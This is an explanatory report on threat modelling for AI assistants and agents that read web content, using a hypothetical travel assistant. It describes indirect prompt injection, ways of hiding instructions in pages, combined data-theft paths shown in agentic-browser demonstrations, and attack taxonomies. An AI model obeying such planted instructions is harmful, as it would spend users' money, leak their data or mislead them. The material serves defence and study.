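# Threat modelling for AI services that process content from the open web

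## What a threat model is and how web content reaches an AI service

Threat modelling means examining a system for ways its security could fail and deciding in advance what to do about each. The resulting threat model is a written account of what the system must protect, who might attack it, which routes they could take, and what the system's makers do about each route. The practice began with ordinary software, and website developers now use it routinely.

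AI services built on large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what text comes next) need their own threat models because many of them read the open web. A search assistant quotes web pages, and an agent (a language model that uses tools to do things such as open pages, send messages or make payments) may act on what they contain. Anyone can write a web page, so web pages are untrusted content, meaning any text, image or file that someone other than the user or the service operator could have written or changed.

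### The vocabulary and the four questions

Suppose a company runs a travel assistant that searches the web for hotels, remembers that its user dislikes ground-floor rooms, and can book with a saved card.

An asset is whatever needs protecting. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web's main standards body, defines it as something of value to one or more stakeholders, which covers safety and reputation as well as data and passwords. The travel assistant's assets include the saved card and, less obviously, the soundness of its hotel recommendations. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns that teams often neglect such abstract assets, although failures there do the most lasting damage.

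An attacker is anyone who tries to steal, damage or misuse an asset. Guides differ on how much detail about attackers to record. MDN's *Threat modeling*, from a documentation site for web developers, advises against modelling them because too much detail biases the analysis. Microsoft's guidance for AI systems includes identifying the adversary and what they want. For web content, the useful facts are probably what an attacker can write and where it will appear, because a rival hotelier and a bored teenager have the same opportunity if both can post a review.

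The attack surface is the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. This definition follows the *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that the operator trusts to different degrees. When the assistant fetches a hotel's page, the text crosses a trust boundary. Safeguards are protections outside the model, such as permission rules or a prompt asking the user to confirm a payment. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all chosen safeguards are in place, which is close to the definition in NIST's *residual risk* entry.

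Threat modelling can be organised around four questions, whose wording took shape between 2006 and 2014, according to *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024), a white paper by the consultant who led the design of Microsoft's threat modelling tool. The first is "What are we working on?" Many teams say "building" instead, but Shostack resists the change because "building" leads a team to analyse the entire product, including finished parts that are expensive to alter, whereas "working on" keeps attention on what is changing now. This advice needs some care when applied to AI services, because Microsoft finds them more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. A team adding a memory feature to the travel assistant therefore has to look at everything that feeds the memory. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*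 says a map of the system should show how the service constructs prompts, reaches its memory, calls tools and takes in outside data, and where a human must approve.

The next two questions are "What can go wrong?" and "What are we going to do about it?" W3C and MDN sort answers to the second into four kinds. The travel company could eliminate a threat by removing the booking feature, or reduce it by requiring confirmation before each payment. It could transfer responsibility, for example by having a payment firm check cards. Or it could accept the threat, record the decision and watch for problems.

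The last question is whether the team did a good job. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* changed this to "a good enough job" to encourage beginners. Shostack, who belongs to the group behind the Manifesto, thinks the change draws attention away from the long term. Scale makes "good enough" hard to judge for an AI service. Microsoft notes that a behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product. It therefore recommends ranking threats by impact and using likelihood only to choose the kind of response.

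For the second question many teams use STRIDE, a checklist that Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, recommended to all Microsoft product teams. The letters stand for six kinds of threat, which Microsoft still defines in the documentation of its modelling tool:

- Spoofing: using someone else's identity, for instance a stolen password.
- Tampering: maliciously changing data.
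- Repudiation: denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise.
- Information disclosure: exposing information to people who should not have it.
- Denial of service: making a system unavailable to its proper users.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining access rights one does not hold.

STRIDE is good at prompting questions. For STRIDE's repudiation category, MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools* suggests asking whether the operator can trace an action to a specific user. The operator of a travel assistant also needs to know whether the user's request or a sentence on a hotel's page led to a booking.

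STRIDE is a loose classification. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, a post by one of the company's engineers, acknowledges that the categories overlap heavily. For example, a web page that takes control of an assistant can fall into three of them: its text poses as a legitimate instruction (spoofing), its author gains the use of the user's permissions (elevation of privilege), and private data may leak as a result (information disclosure). A page that only lies about a hotel does not fit any category well, because its owner has not altered anyone's data or gained any access, even though the assistant's recommendation is wrong.

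### Four routes from the web into a model

Web content can first reach an AI service through training. Developers gather text with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy pages, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. A planted page has no effect until a model trained on the copy goes into service, which can take months. After that, it can affect every user of the model for as long as the model stays in use. Taking down the original page does not change the trained model, and a stored copy of the crawl may be used to train the next one. Developers filter what they collect, but according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the volume is too large to filter completely, so incorrect material is likely to get in.

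Search and retrieval bring text in after training. The service looks up the user's question in a search engine or a retrieval store, which is a searchable collection of documents, and picks passages for the model to read. A planted passage influences an answer only when someone asks a question that matches it. It can keep influencing answers to matching questions until the index drops or refreshes its copy, even if the original page has already been corrected.

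With live browsing, web content affects the agent immediately. The agent opens a page in the middle of a task and reads what the server sends at that moment. This may differ from what the same address served an hour earlier or serves to other visitors, so an earlier check of the page is weak evidence of what the agent will read. The text normally stays in the agent's context until the task ends or the service removes it to save space, but removing it doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending a message.

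Some services save notes from one session and load them into later ones, so a web page the assistant reads once can affect it a day or a year later. The assistant may save something from the page as a "fact" or a "preference", then read it in a later session as part of its own records. The effect lasts until the note expires or someone deletes it. Unless the service records where each note came from, nothing in the later session shows that the content came from a third party.

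A company that discovers a malicious page may therefore have to clean up to four places, each on its own timetable, and there may be no quick fix for the trained model.

### One context, no dependable border

The service puts retrieved passages, browsed pages and stored notes into the context, along with instructions, the conversation and tool results. The context is everything the model receives as input at one time. The service joins these into a single sequence. Software then cuts the sequence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "book" starts out with the same embedding whether the user typed it or it came from a hotel's website.

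Developers put labels around a fetched page or explicitly tell the model to treat it only as information. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels and warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary, since the model has to interpret them like everything else it reads. Training can make models follow the labels more reliably. In *LLMON* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on text with explicit markup separating instructions from data, then tested whether the models carried out the one designated instruction among several competing ones. Accuracy rose sharply to above 83%, which is still well below the reliability people expect of a security control.

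Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that the gap cannot close completely inside a model of the usual design. Part of their argument asks how well any detector could tell, from the model's internal numbers alone, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted pieces are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

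$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical patterns of numbers to 1 when the patterns never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the best possible detector is still wrong once in a hundred times. Only a TV of exactly 1 brings the error to zero.

How much this proves depends on how far the patterns that instructions and web pages produce in the model overlap. The initial embeddings certainly overlap, because instructions and web pages share a vocabulary. In the deeper layers, where the model decides whether to call a tool, it has mixed in position and surrounding words, and Pant and colleagues assume that the patterns still overlap. In support, they cite published attacks in which meaningless strings of characters got a model to comply with requests it had refused.

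Their main theorem also concerns a narrower property than most defenders have in mind. The property requires decisions such as authorising a tool to depend on what untrusted text means and never on how it is encoded. A model that obeyed every plainly worded instruction on a web page could have this property. The theorem does not cover designs that enforce separation by construction: separate processing for trusted and untrusted text, hard limits on which text can influence which computation, or a conventional program outside the model that decides which actions to permit. Any operator can use such a program today.

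### The NCSC's comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, the best-known earlier case of data being treated as commands. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website pastes a visitor's text straight into an SQL query. If the text includes characters that have a meaning in SQL, the database treats part of it as a command and may then reveal or alter records that the visitor has no right to access.

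Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program first sends the database a query with an empty slot, and the database fixes the query's structure. The program then fills the slot with the visitor's text. Because the structure is already fixed, the text can only be a value, whatever characters it contains. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) emphasises that this works without anyone having to recognise a malicious entry.

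*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, warns against treating the two attacks as alike. It was written by David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research. An earlier NCSC post had described prompt injection as something a user does by typing an input that makes a model misbehave. The newer post faults developers for combining their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then treating the answer as if a robust boundary had separated the two. In its example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve the application. Because the candidate never touches the system, this is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in untrusted content so that a model reading it follows them instead of its user or operator.

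David C argues that a fix for SQL injection can enforce the difference a database engine already makes between commands and values, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far and has no built-in difference to enforce. Detecting attacks, training models to rank instructions above data and marking the data all "overlay" a distinction on a technology that lacks one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be". The wording varies from "very possible" in one place to a flat statement elsewhere that the risk can't be mitigated, and the evidence supports only the cautious version.

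SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when websites everywhere depended on databases but most had not yet protected them. Developers are now adding language models to most kinds of application, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches.

### The confused deputy

Instead of the SQL comparison, the post offers the older idea of a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. N. Hardy named the problem in a 1988 paper that papers on AI agents, including *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), still cite. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory that also held the billing file. A user asked the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler used its own permission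 to overwrite the bills. The definition has four parts: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result.

A deputy of that kind can be fixed. If the compiler opened the output file with the user's permissions, the attempt would fail. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the same fix to an AI agent that can read a salary database its user is not allowed to see, by having the agent act with the user's permissions rather than its own.

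This remedy fails against web content. The travel assistant's user is entitled to spend from the saved card, so a check on the user's permissions passes even when text on a hotel's page prompted the purchase. The service has to identify whose words caused the action, but its context mixes the user's words with the page's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes two further complications. The agent's decisions are probabilistic, and authority often passes through a chain of people, agents and services, so the last service receives a valid credential and cannot detect that a stranger's text started the request.

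The agency calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because developers can repair an ordinary deputy, but a language model stays open to confusion however well they train it. David C advises limiting what a confused model can do and reconsidering uses that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The post also passes on a rule, from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that comes close to the fix for an ordinary deputy: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, after reading a hotel's website, the travel assistant could do only what the hotel may do, so it could not book rooms on the user's card.

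Practitioners quoted by the trade press largely accepted the NCSC's diagnosis. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can't Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) recommends surrounding the model with conventional controls and assuming that attackers can override its instructions. Researchers have argued more about the comparison with SQL injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) sides with the agency because SQL injection usually stays within the database, whereas a prompt injection can reach whatever the application's tools can touch. David C acknowledges that SQL injection can sometimes let an attacker run code on the database server. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) sees the danger in defenders expecting a root fix like the parameterised query. On that reading, the analogy misleads only about the fix and can still describe how an attack works.

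The clearest dissent comes from *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), which finds "real merit" in the analogy with SQL injection. Engineers spent years trying to clean up inputs before they solved SQL injection by changing the architecture. The paper expects prompt injection to need a similar change, perhaps special tokens that mark trust boundaries in the model's input. The *Adaptive Evaluation* paper explains that nobody has managed this yet because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, and ordinary language does not. David C also wants the protection to come from design, with fixed rules outside the model constraining its actions, so the two sides are closer than their language implies. They still disagree about whether anyone can ever build a trust boundary into the model itself. *Authorization Propagation* points out that even this would leave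 other problems to solve, since websites still struggled with logins and access rights long after they adopted parameterised queries.

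## Trust boundaries, attackers and the list of attack classes

Nobody has yet built a dependable trust boundary inside a language model, so operators have to draw their boundaries around it. To do that, they need to map what is worth protecting, where data enters and leaves the service, and who could have written each thing the model reads.

### The travel assistant's assets and data flows

Suppose the travel company now also lets its assistant read the user's email, so that it can find booking confirmations. Another company runs the language model behind the assistant. The assets are:

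- the saved card and the money it gives access to
- the mailbox, which holds much more than travel plans, including bank letters and links for resetting passwords
- the conversation and the itinerary, which together show when the user's home will be empty
- the saved preferences, which need to stay accurate as well as private
- the soundness of the recommendations
- the company's computing budget, and its records of why the assistant made each booking

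Data enters or leaves the model's context along eight paths.

| Data flow | Who is at the other end |
|---|---|
| The user's request, into the context | The user |
| Search results and web pages, into the context | Anyone who can publish a page or add something to one |
| Email, into the context | Anyone who has the user's address |
| Saved notes, into the context | The assistant, drawing on anything it read in earlier sessions |
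| The context, to the model | The model's provider, which receives everything the model reads |
| Queries, page addresses and form entries, to the web | The search engine and every site the assistant opens |
| New notes, into storage | Later sessions, which will read them as the assistant's own records |
| Payment orders, to the payment firm | Whoever receives the money |

Training is a ninth path, but it runs through the model's provider, who collected web text long before this user signed up.

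A trust boundary belongs on every path except the user's own request. The mailbox needs particular care because it is both an asset, containing some of the user's most private data, and a route of attack, since any stranger can send mail to it. Saved notes cause a similar problem because their content may have come from a hotel's website.

### What each attacker can write

The owner of a website has the most control over what an agent reads there. *SecureWebArena* (2025), a benchmark for web agents, assumes an attacker who controls a site's structure, styling and content and can add scripts that raise pop-ups. This attacker cannot change the browser's address bar and settings or the agent's system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. *AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes how an owner's server can also detect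 that a visitor is an AI agent and send it a page that looks normal but contains material no human visitor receives. *WAInjectBench* (2025), which tests detectors of prompt injection, assumes that anyone who has broken into a site has the same powers as its owner. Setting up a new website costs very little, so an attacker's main difficulty is getting the agent to open it.

An attacker who posts a review or a product listing on another company's site has less control, because the platform decides the layout and the attacker can fill only one slot with text or perhaps an image. The advantage is that the attacker's words appear on a busy site that the assistant was going to read anyway. *Prismata* (2026), a defence that limits what web agents can do, distinguishes user content such as comments from "hosted-party" content such as a marketplace seller's listing. The distinction is useful for the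 travel assistant, which can often ignore comments but can't compare hotels without reading their listings.

An attacker can also write on one site to cause harm on another. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) models an attacker who posts to a shared document, a support ticket, a review or a third-party guide, and targets a different service where the user is signed in. The attacker can link to that service's public pages, including one that asks the user to grant access to an account. Anyone with a free forum account can do most of this. The attacker cannot change the user's task, the agent's prompt, the model, the browser or the network.

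Advertisers and suppliers of embedded content write into pages that someone else publishes. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that a site's owner may not know what is on the finished page, because the page loads material from other companies, some of which load material from further companies, and their scripts can alter one another's work. A payment form or an advertisement may sit in a frame, a window within the page that shows content from a different site. An attacker could reach the page without controlling any of these companies, by supplying a promotional note that an honest company's script then inserts. The paper proposes distrusting everything in third-party frames, every element that a third party's script creates or changes, and every change that the browser cannot trace to a particular script.

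To reach the assistant through search, an attacker needs a page that ranks for the right question. The attacker can choose the topic but can't easily target one person. For example, a page about quiet hotels in Lisbon will reach people looking for one, but the attacker can't easily single out one of them. Advertising can be more precise, and *Prismata* allows for attackers who use web tracking to work out an agent's current task.

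An attacker who hopes to reach the training data needs only a public page that crawlers are likely to copy and that passes the developer's filters. The attacker doesn't need to attract a particular user, but gets very little feedback, because the page takes a long time to have any effect, if it has one at all.

One person can hold several of these positions. A hotelier might own a website, list the hotel on a booking platform, buy advertisements and write reviews of a competing hotel. The threat model should assume a well-informed attacker in every position. *The Agent Clicks Approve* assumes that the attacker knows the agent's software, model and defences, which is reasonable for a public product because the attacker can open an account and try it.

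### Four trust zones and four violations

How much harm a page can do depends on where the service lets data go after processing it, not just on who can write it. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in January 2026, offers a way to assess that harm for agentic browsers (web browsers with a built-in AI agent).

The threat model has four trust zones. The chat context contains the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers run the language model, and data sent there leaves the user's control. Browsing origins are the sites the user deals with, each holding its own private data. An origin is roughly one website, and browsers keep origins separate from each other. The external network is everything else, including sites and documents that attackers control.

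Each tool the agent has moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the unsafe movements into four classes:

- Injection: a tool adds text from an untrusted source to the chat context.
- Context in: a tool brings sensitive data from the user's sites into the chat context, and from there to the model's provider.
- Reverse context in: data from the chat context changes something on the user's side, for example by signing the user in to a site or adding to the browsing history.
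- Context out: data from the chat context goes into a request to the outside world, where an attacker may be able to see it.

"Violation" is a slightly misleading word for these, because most are part of the tools' intended use. A travel assistant, for example, could not search for hotels without bringing web text into its context. The risk comes from leaving the paths open without controls, especially when several are open together.

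Trail of Bits demonstrated these attacks on several products. Injection alone made an agent repeat a false claim about who first walked on the moon and recommend a company that does not exist. That is harmful if the user relies on the answer, but nothing private leaves the browser. Injection combined with context out gave the researchers the contents of the conversation. Adding context in let them collect data from other services where the user was signed in. They also combined injection with reverse context in to silently sign the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might enter private information, thinking the account was their own.

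Combinations do more harm because each violation supplies something the others lack. Injection gives the attacker influence over the agent but no data to steal. Context in puts valuable data within the agent's reach, which is harmless to the user as long as the agent acts only for the user and the model's provider is trustworthy. Context out provides a way to send that data to the attacker. The travel assistant opens all three paths in ordinary use because it reads hotel pages, reads email and opens links.

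The demonstrations show that these attacks are possible, but the post gives no success rates. It also doesn't name the products, because the vendors declined to take part in coordinated disclosure, so readers can't easily check whether the vendors have since fixed the flaws.

This way of looking at harm is useful because it shows that a defender can stop a theft by closing any one of the paths it needs. Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins, which closes the context in and reverse context in paths. The agent then can't use any service through the user's existing sessions, which is much of what people want it for. A longer-term proposal keeps a list of every origin that has contributed to the chat. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests freely. If it contains one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin, and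 if it contains more than one, the agent may send none. The rule is clear but perhaps too strict for travel. An assistant that had read two hotels' pages could not contact either hotel to make a booking, unless the company found a safe way to start again with a clean context.

The travel assistant also does not fit neatly into the four zones. Its mailbox would count as a browsing origin because it holds private data, yet strangers write much of what is in it. Trail of Bits found the same problem on Instagram, where an attacker's direct message led the agent to leak contact names and message excerpts after the user asked for a summary. The zones have no separate place for notes that outlast the session. The company should treat the assistant's saved memory as a separate zone and check both what goes in and what comes out.

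### When a site's owner can be trusted

Several recent defences for web agents depend on site owners being honest. In *Position*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) propose "compile-and-execute", their term for having an agent write a complete program for the user's task before reading anything from the live site, then run it without changing its steps. If the task is to summarise reviews, a malicious review may spoil the summary, but it cannot add a purchase, because the program has no step for buying anything.

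Such a program needs functions for using the site, such as one that fetches reviews, and these functions have to do what their documentation promises. A dishonest site owner could break the arrangement by offering a function that does something else. Piet and colleagues therefore treat website owners as trusted, reasoning that owners who attacked their own users would damage their reputations. Their attackers are third parties such as commenters, sellers and advertisers. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a working system of this kind and makes the same assumption about owners, but adds that a stranger's review remains untrusted even when it arrives through the site's trusted interface.

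In measurements of the open web, site operators placed most of the injections. This limits the argument that reputation deters operators, but doesn't refute it. A large marketplace depends on returning customers, but the operator of an obscure site may have no reputation to lose, and visitors are unlikely to complain about text they cannot see. An owner who adds a line asking AI assistants to recommend the business may not even consider it an attack.

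*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) defends the assumption differently. Site owners label the parts of their pages that strangers can write, and the agent's software uses the labels to protect the model. The paper argues that any guarantee must start from something trusted, and that an honest owner is a modest requirement because an outright malicious site can already do harm as soon as it loads. This argument has some force, since Trail of Bits notes that many agentic browsers run on browser code that is weeks or months behind on security fixes.

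Browsers make it tolerably safe to open strangers' websites by isolating each site from the others. An agent that carries information between sites weakens that isolation, so a malicious page may be able to do far more through the agent than it could just by loading in a browser. This is a reason to keep malicious site owners in the threat model.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* also excludes attackers who control the site itself. It separately excludes attackers who could reach their goal with their own scripts, because they do not need the agent, and this reasoning suggests a better test for when to trust a site. An airline that wanted to overcharge a passenger could do so in its own booking system, so trusting its site adds little risk as long as the agent has only what the passenger would have given the airline anyway. Once the agent also has the contents of a mailbox, or a card that works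 elsewhere, the site's owner has something to gain from manipulating it.

So the assumption is defensible when the task stays on a site that the user or the operator chose in advance, and the agent carries only what the site's owner could already obtain. The travel company can reasonably trust its payment firm, which it selected and has a contract with. It can trust the email provider to deliver mail correctly, but not the people who send the mail. It should not trust a hotel's website that turned up in a search. An honest owner's site can still be broken into, which is why *WAInjectBench* treats a compromised site like a malicious one.

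The evidence that compile-and-execute would be practical comes from a setting where owners are easy to trust. Six annotators examined 860 tasks on the simulated sites of WebArena, a standard test for web agents, and judged that a program fixed in advance could complete every task. For 81% of the tasks, the program would not need a language model while running. But the annotators assumed that each site offered a complete and trustworthy interface, and nobody ran an agent on the tasks. The existing interface for WebArena's forum supports only 33% of the forum's 129 tasks. Piet and colleagues accept that some jobs involve open-ended exploration or sites with no trustworthy interface. Finding a hotel the user has never heard of is probably one of these jobs.

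### What the published lists leave out

A company that has mapped its attackers can compare its map with published lists of attack classes. These lists group attacks differently, and a problem with its own heading in one may be missing from another.

| Problem | Franklin and colleagues | OWASP (2026), language models | Sotiropoulos and colleagues, agents | Vassilev and colleagues, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
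| Instructions hidden in a page | Content Injection, Behavioural Control | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack | Indirect Prompt Injection |
| A misleading page without instructions | Semantic Manipulation | Misinformation, in part | No separate class | No separate entry |
| Text planted in training data | No separate class | Data and Model Poisoning | No separate class | Data Poisoning and related entries |
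| Text planted in a memory | Cognitive State | Prompt Injection, in part | Memory and Context Poisoning | No separate entry |
| Data theft or unauthorised actions | Behavioural Control | Sensitive Information Disclosure, Excessive Agency | Tool Misuse, Identity and Privilege Abuse | Several entries under privacy |

Franklin and colleagues sort attacks by which part of the agent's operation they affect. Four of their classes cover attacks on the agent's perception, reasoning, memory and learning, and actions. Systemic traps exploit the behaviour of many agents at once, and human-in-the-loop traps use an agent to deceive the person supervising it. Theirs is the only one of the lists with a full class for content that distorts an agent's reasoning without an overt command. It has no class for pages planted in a model's original training data, although they discuss how stories about a model may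 end up in later training data.

The evidence for the six classes is uneven. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes Franklin as writing that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper, however, describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical. Some of its support for systemic traps comes from fake traffic reports in navigation apps and from the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which the algorithms were not language models.

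OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for ranking software security risks, publishes one list for language-model applications and another for agents. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the new edition by the security vendor Invicti, the first list covers a model used as a component of an application, and the second covers a model that acts. A service like the travel assistant needs both lists.

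For the 2026 edition of the language-model list, OWASP checked its members' votes against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for a quarter. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP attributes the low incident count to security teams' efforts to fight prompt injection. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences work. That doesn't follow, because vulnerability databases contain only flaws that somebody noticed, traced and reported, and a hidden sentence that changes a hotel recommendation could easily go unnoticed.

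Misinformation had the opposite result, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. OWASP's class covers any false or misleading output, including what the model itself makes up, so it does not separate out cases where someone writes a page to mislead the model. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) tried to match OWASP's 2025 classes to CWE, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. They found an equivalent for every class except misinformation, which they say comes from how models generate text and not from a flaw in the code.

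The list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), appeared in December 2025 and gives a known incident for most of its ten classes. These include misuse of tools, poisoned memory and people's excessive trust in an agent's explanations, but there is again no class for misleading pages. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises Agent Goal Hijack as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or "decision path". That wording could be stretched to cover a dishonest review, but a team that reads "hijack" will probably look for hidden commands.

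Researchers who build defences often deliberately exclude misleading content from the attacks they cover. Piet and colleagues count a review that tells an agent to ignore its budget as an attack, but not a set of fake reviews praising the second-best headphones, since these could fool a person too. *Prismata* also leaves fake reviews to the model's judgment when the task requires reading reviews. These limits are sensible for a paper about one mechanism, but the travel company cannot adopt them, because its users will blame the assistant for a bad hotel whichever kind of text caused the mistake.

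*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index places indirect prompt injection under the goals of making a system unavailable, corrupting its results and compromising privacy. A team that has considered only data theft will find two more harms there. The index has no separate entries for an agent's memory or for misleading pages, and the taxonomy excludes inaccuracy that no attacker caused.

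MITRE ATLAS (2026), a catalogue from the US research organisation MITRE, breaks attacks into steps. Its May 2026 data listed 101 techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different stages. The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE (2026) credits one project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and Zenity, a security company, worked with MITRE on 14 for agents, including the poisoning of an agent's context. This detail is valuable for reconstructing an incident but less convenient for deciding what to protect, because one malicious page may involve several techniques and the catalogue does not start from any particular service's assets. Because it catalogues what adversaries do, it also does not naturally cover an honest page that is out of date.

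In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) criticises sorting threats by type more broadly, because a designer cannot tell from an attack's name which component to protect or how long the attack may take to work. Chu placed 116 papers on a grid of seven system layers and four timescales. None of the benchmarks surveyed tested attacks that accumulate across sessions or lie dormant in a model's training. No second person checked the sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain. The gap in testing still matters to the travel company, whose assistant could save a false preference in March and act on it in August.

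### A rule for including a class

The travel company would do better to include an attack class only if an attacker has a route to the service, an asset is at stake, and someone has published evidence that the attack works. Copying every class from every list would produce a long document with many duplicates.

Indirect prompt injection meets all three conditions because the assistant reads strangers' pages and email, it has access to the mailbox and the card, and Trail of Bits has demonstrated the attack on real products. Misleading content qualifies because it can make the recommendations unsound, and Franklin and colleagues cite many experiments in which wording or framing changed a model's judgment. Poisoned content qualifies because it can get into the saved notes, the search index and the model's training. Data theft and forged actions are mostly results of these attacks, but they need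 separate analysis because the safeguards against them are different.

The company can leave other classes off its main list. Franklin and colleagues describe attacks that get an agent to create a malicious sub-agent, and they cite early experimental support. The travel assistant cannot create sub-agents, so these attacks have no route. Tampered model files and stolen staff passwords are serious threats, but they don't arrive through web content, so the company should deal with them elsewhere in its security planning. Attacks that steer thousands of agents towards the same scarce resource have a plausible route and a possible victim, but the published evidence for language-model agents is still limited, so the company might put them on a watch list.

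A convincing demonstration by researchers should be enough to include an attack class, provided the threat model notes that there is no other evidence. If the company required a large number of recorded incidents, it would have to leave out prompt injection. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) describe a grading scheme that could be used here, in which "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Deceiving the user at the moment of approval would enter the threat model with a low grade of this kind. The evidence is early, but the confirmation prompt may be the last safeguard between a malicious page and the saved card.

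The company should also keep a list of the attack classes it left out, with the reason for each. If it later gives the assistant sub-agents to compare flights and hotels in parallel, its reason for leaving out attacks that rely on sub-agents will no longer apply.

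## Indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in web pages

In indirect prompt injection, a model follows instructions planted in untrusted content instead of those from its user or operator. It is the best documented class on the travel company's list. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not What You've Signed Up For* and showed that an outsider could manipulate an application built on a language model without using the application.

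### Where the class begins and ends

In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions into the service. An injection is indirect if someone else wrote the instructions, even if the user submits them. For example, when a traveller pastes a hotel's page containing a line of invisible instructions into the chat, the injection is indirect because the traveller did not write the line and does not know it is there.

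Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its safety rules, for example by explaining how to make a weapon, whereas an injection does not have to break any. Booking an expensive suite is an ordinary task for the travel assistant, and it is harmful here only because the hotel asked for it and the customer did not. Some attackers combine the two techniques by first telling the model, in the planted text, that its rules no longer apply.

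Misleading content changes a model's conclusions without giving it any instruction. A page that falsely claims a hotel won an award is misleading, while one that tells AI assistants to rank the hotel first is an injection, even if the hotel is the best in town. Some text is hard to classify because it presents an order as a fact, such as a statement that guests must pay a deposit through a certain link before they can see any prices. An assistant that pays may have followed an instruction or acted on a claim it believed.

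An injection also becomes poisoned content if it outlasts the task, for instance because the assistant saves it in its notes. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, puts retrieval stores and training data in a separate "supply-chain" category because most researchers treat that data as trusted. The travel company shouldn't trust its retrieval store, since it may contain the same hotel pages that the assistant would otherwise read live.

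### What a person sees and what the model receives

The instructions are usually hidden, though they don't have to be, and the web offers many places to hide them. They can be placed in headers, which are short labelled lines that the server sends before the page and that the browser reads but never displays. They can also be placed in the page's code, in developers' comments, summaries for search engines, or descriptions of images for people who cannot see them. Styling rules can make text tiny or the same colour as the background. Marketers were using white text on a white background to fool search engines 25 years ago, and *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the technique has now appeared in a US court filing. Instructions can also appear as words inside an image.

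Many services run a web page through an extractor, a program that pulls out the text and discards the code around it, so the model does not receive the page as a browser shows it. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested the effect of extraction by publishing a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions for AI assistants, five hidden and one in a visible note.

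Four of the six hidden instructions reached the model. The extractor ignored the styling rules, so it passed on text that no visitor could see, in the same form as the collection days. It kept only ordinary text, so it dropped the instructions in a comment and in an image description. The model received the £52 subscription price that visitors saw, along with a request to tell the user that the service was free.

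An agent that works from screenshots misses text that the browser doesn't display, but it can read words in a picture, which a text extractor would miss. The travel company therefore needs to know exactly what its own software passes to the model. It can find out easily with a harmless test page like Saxton's.

### A count of injections on the open web

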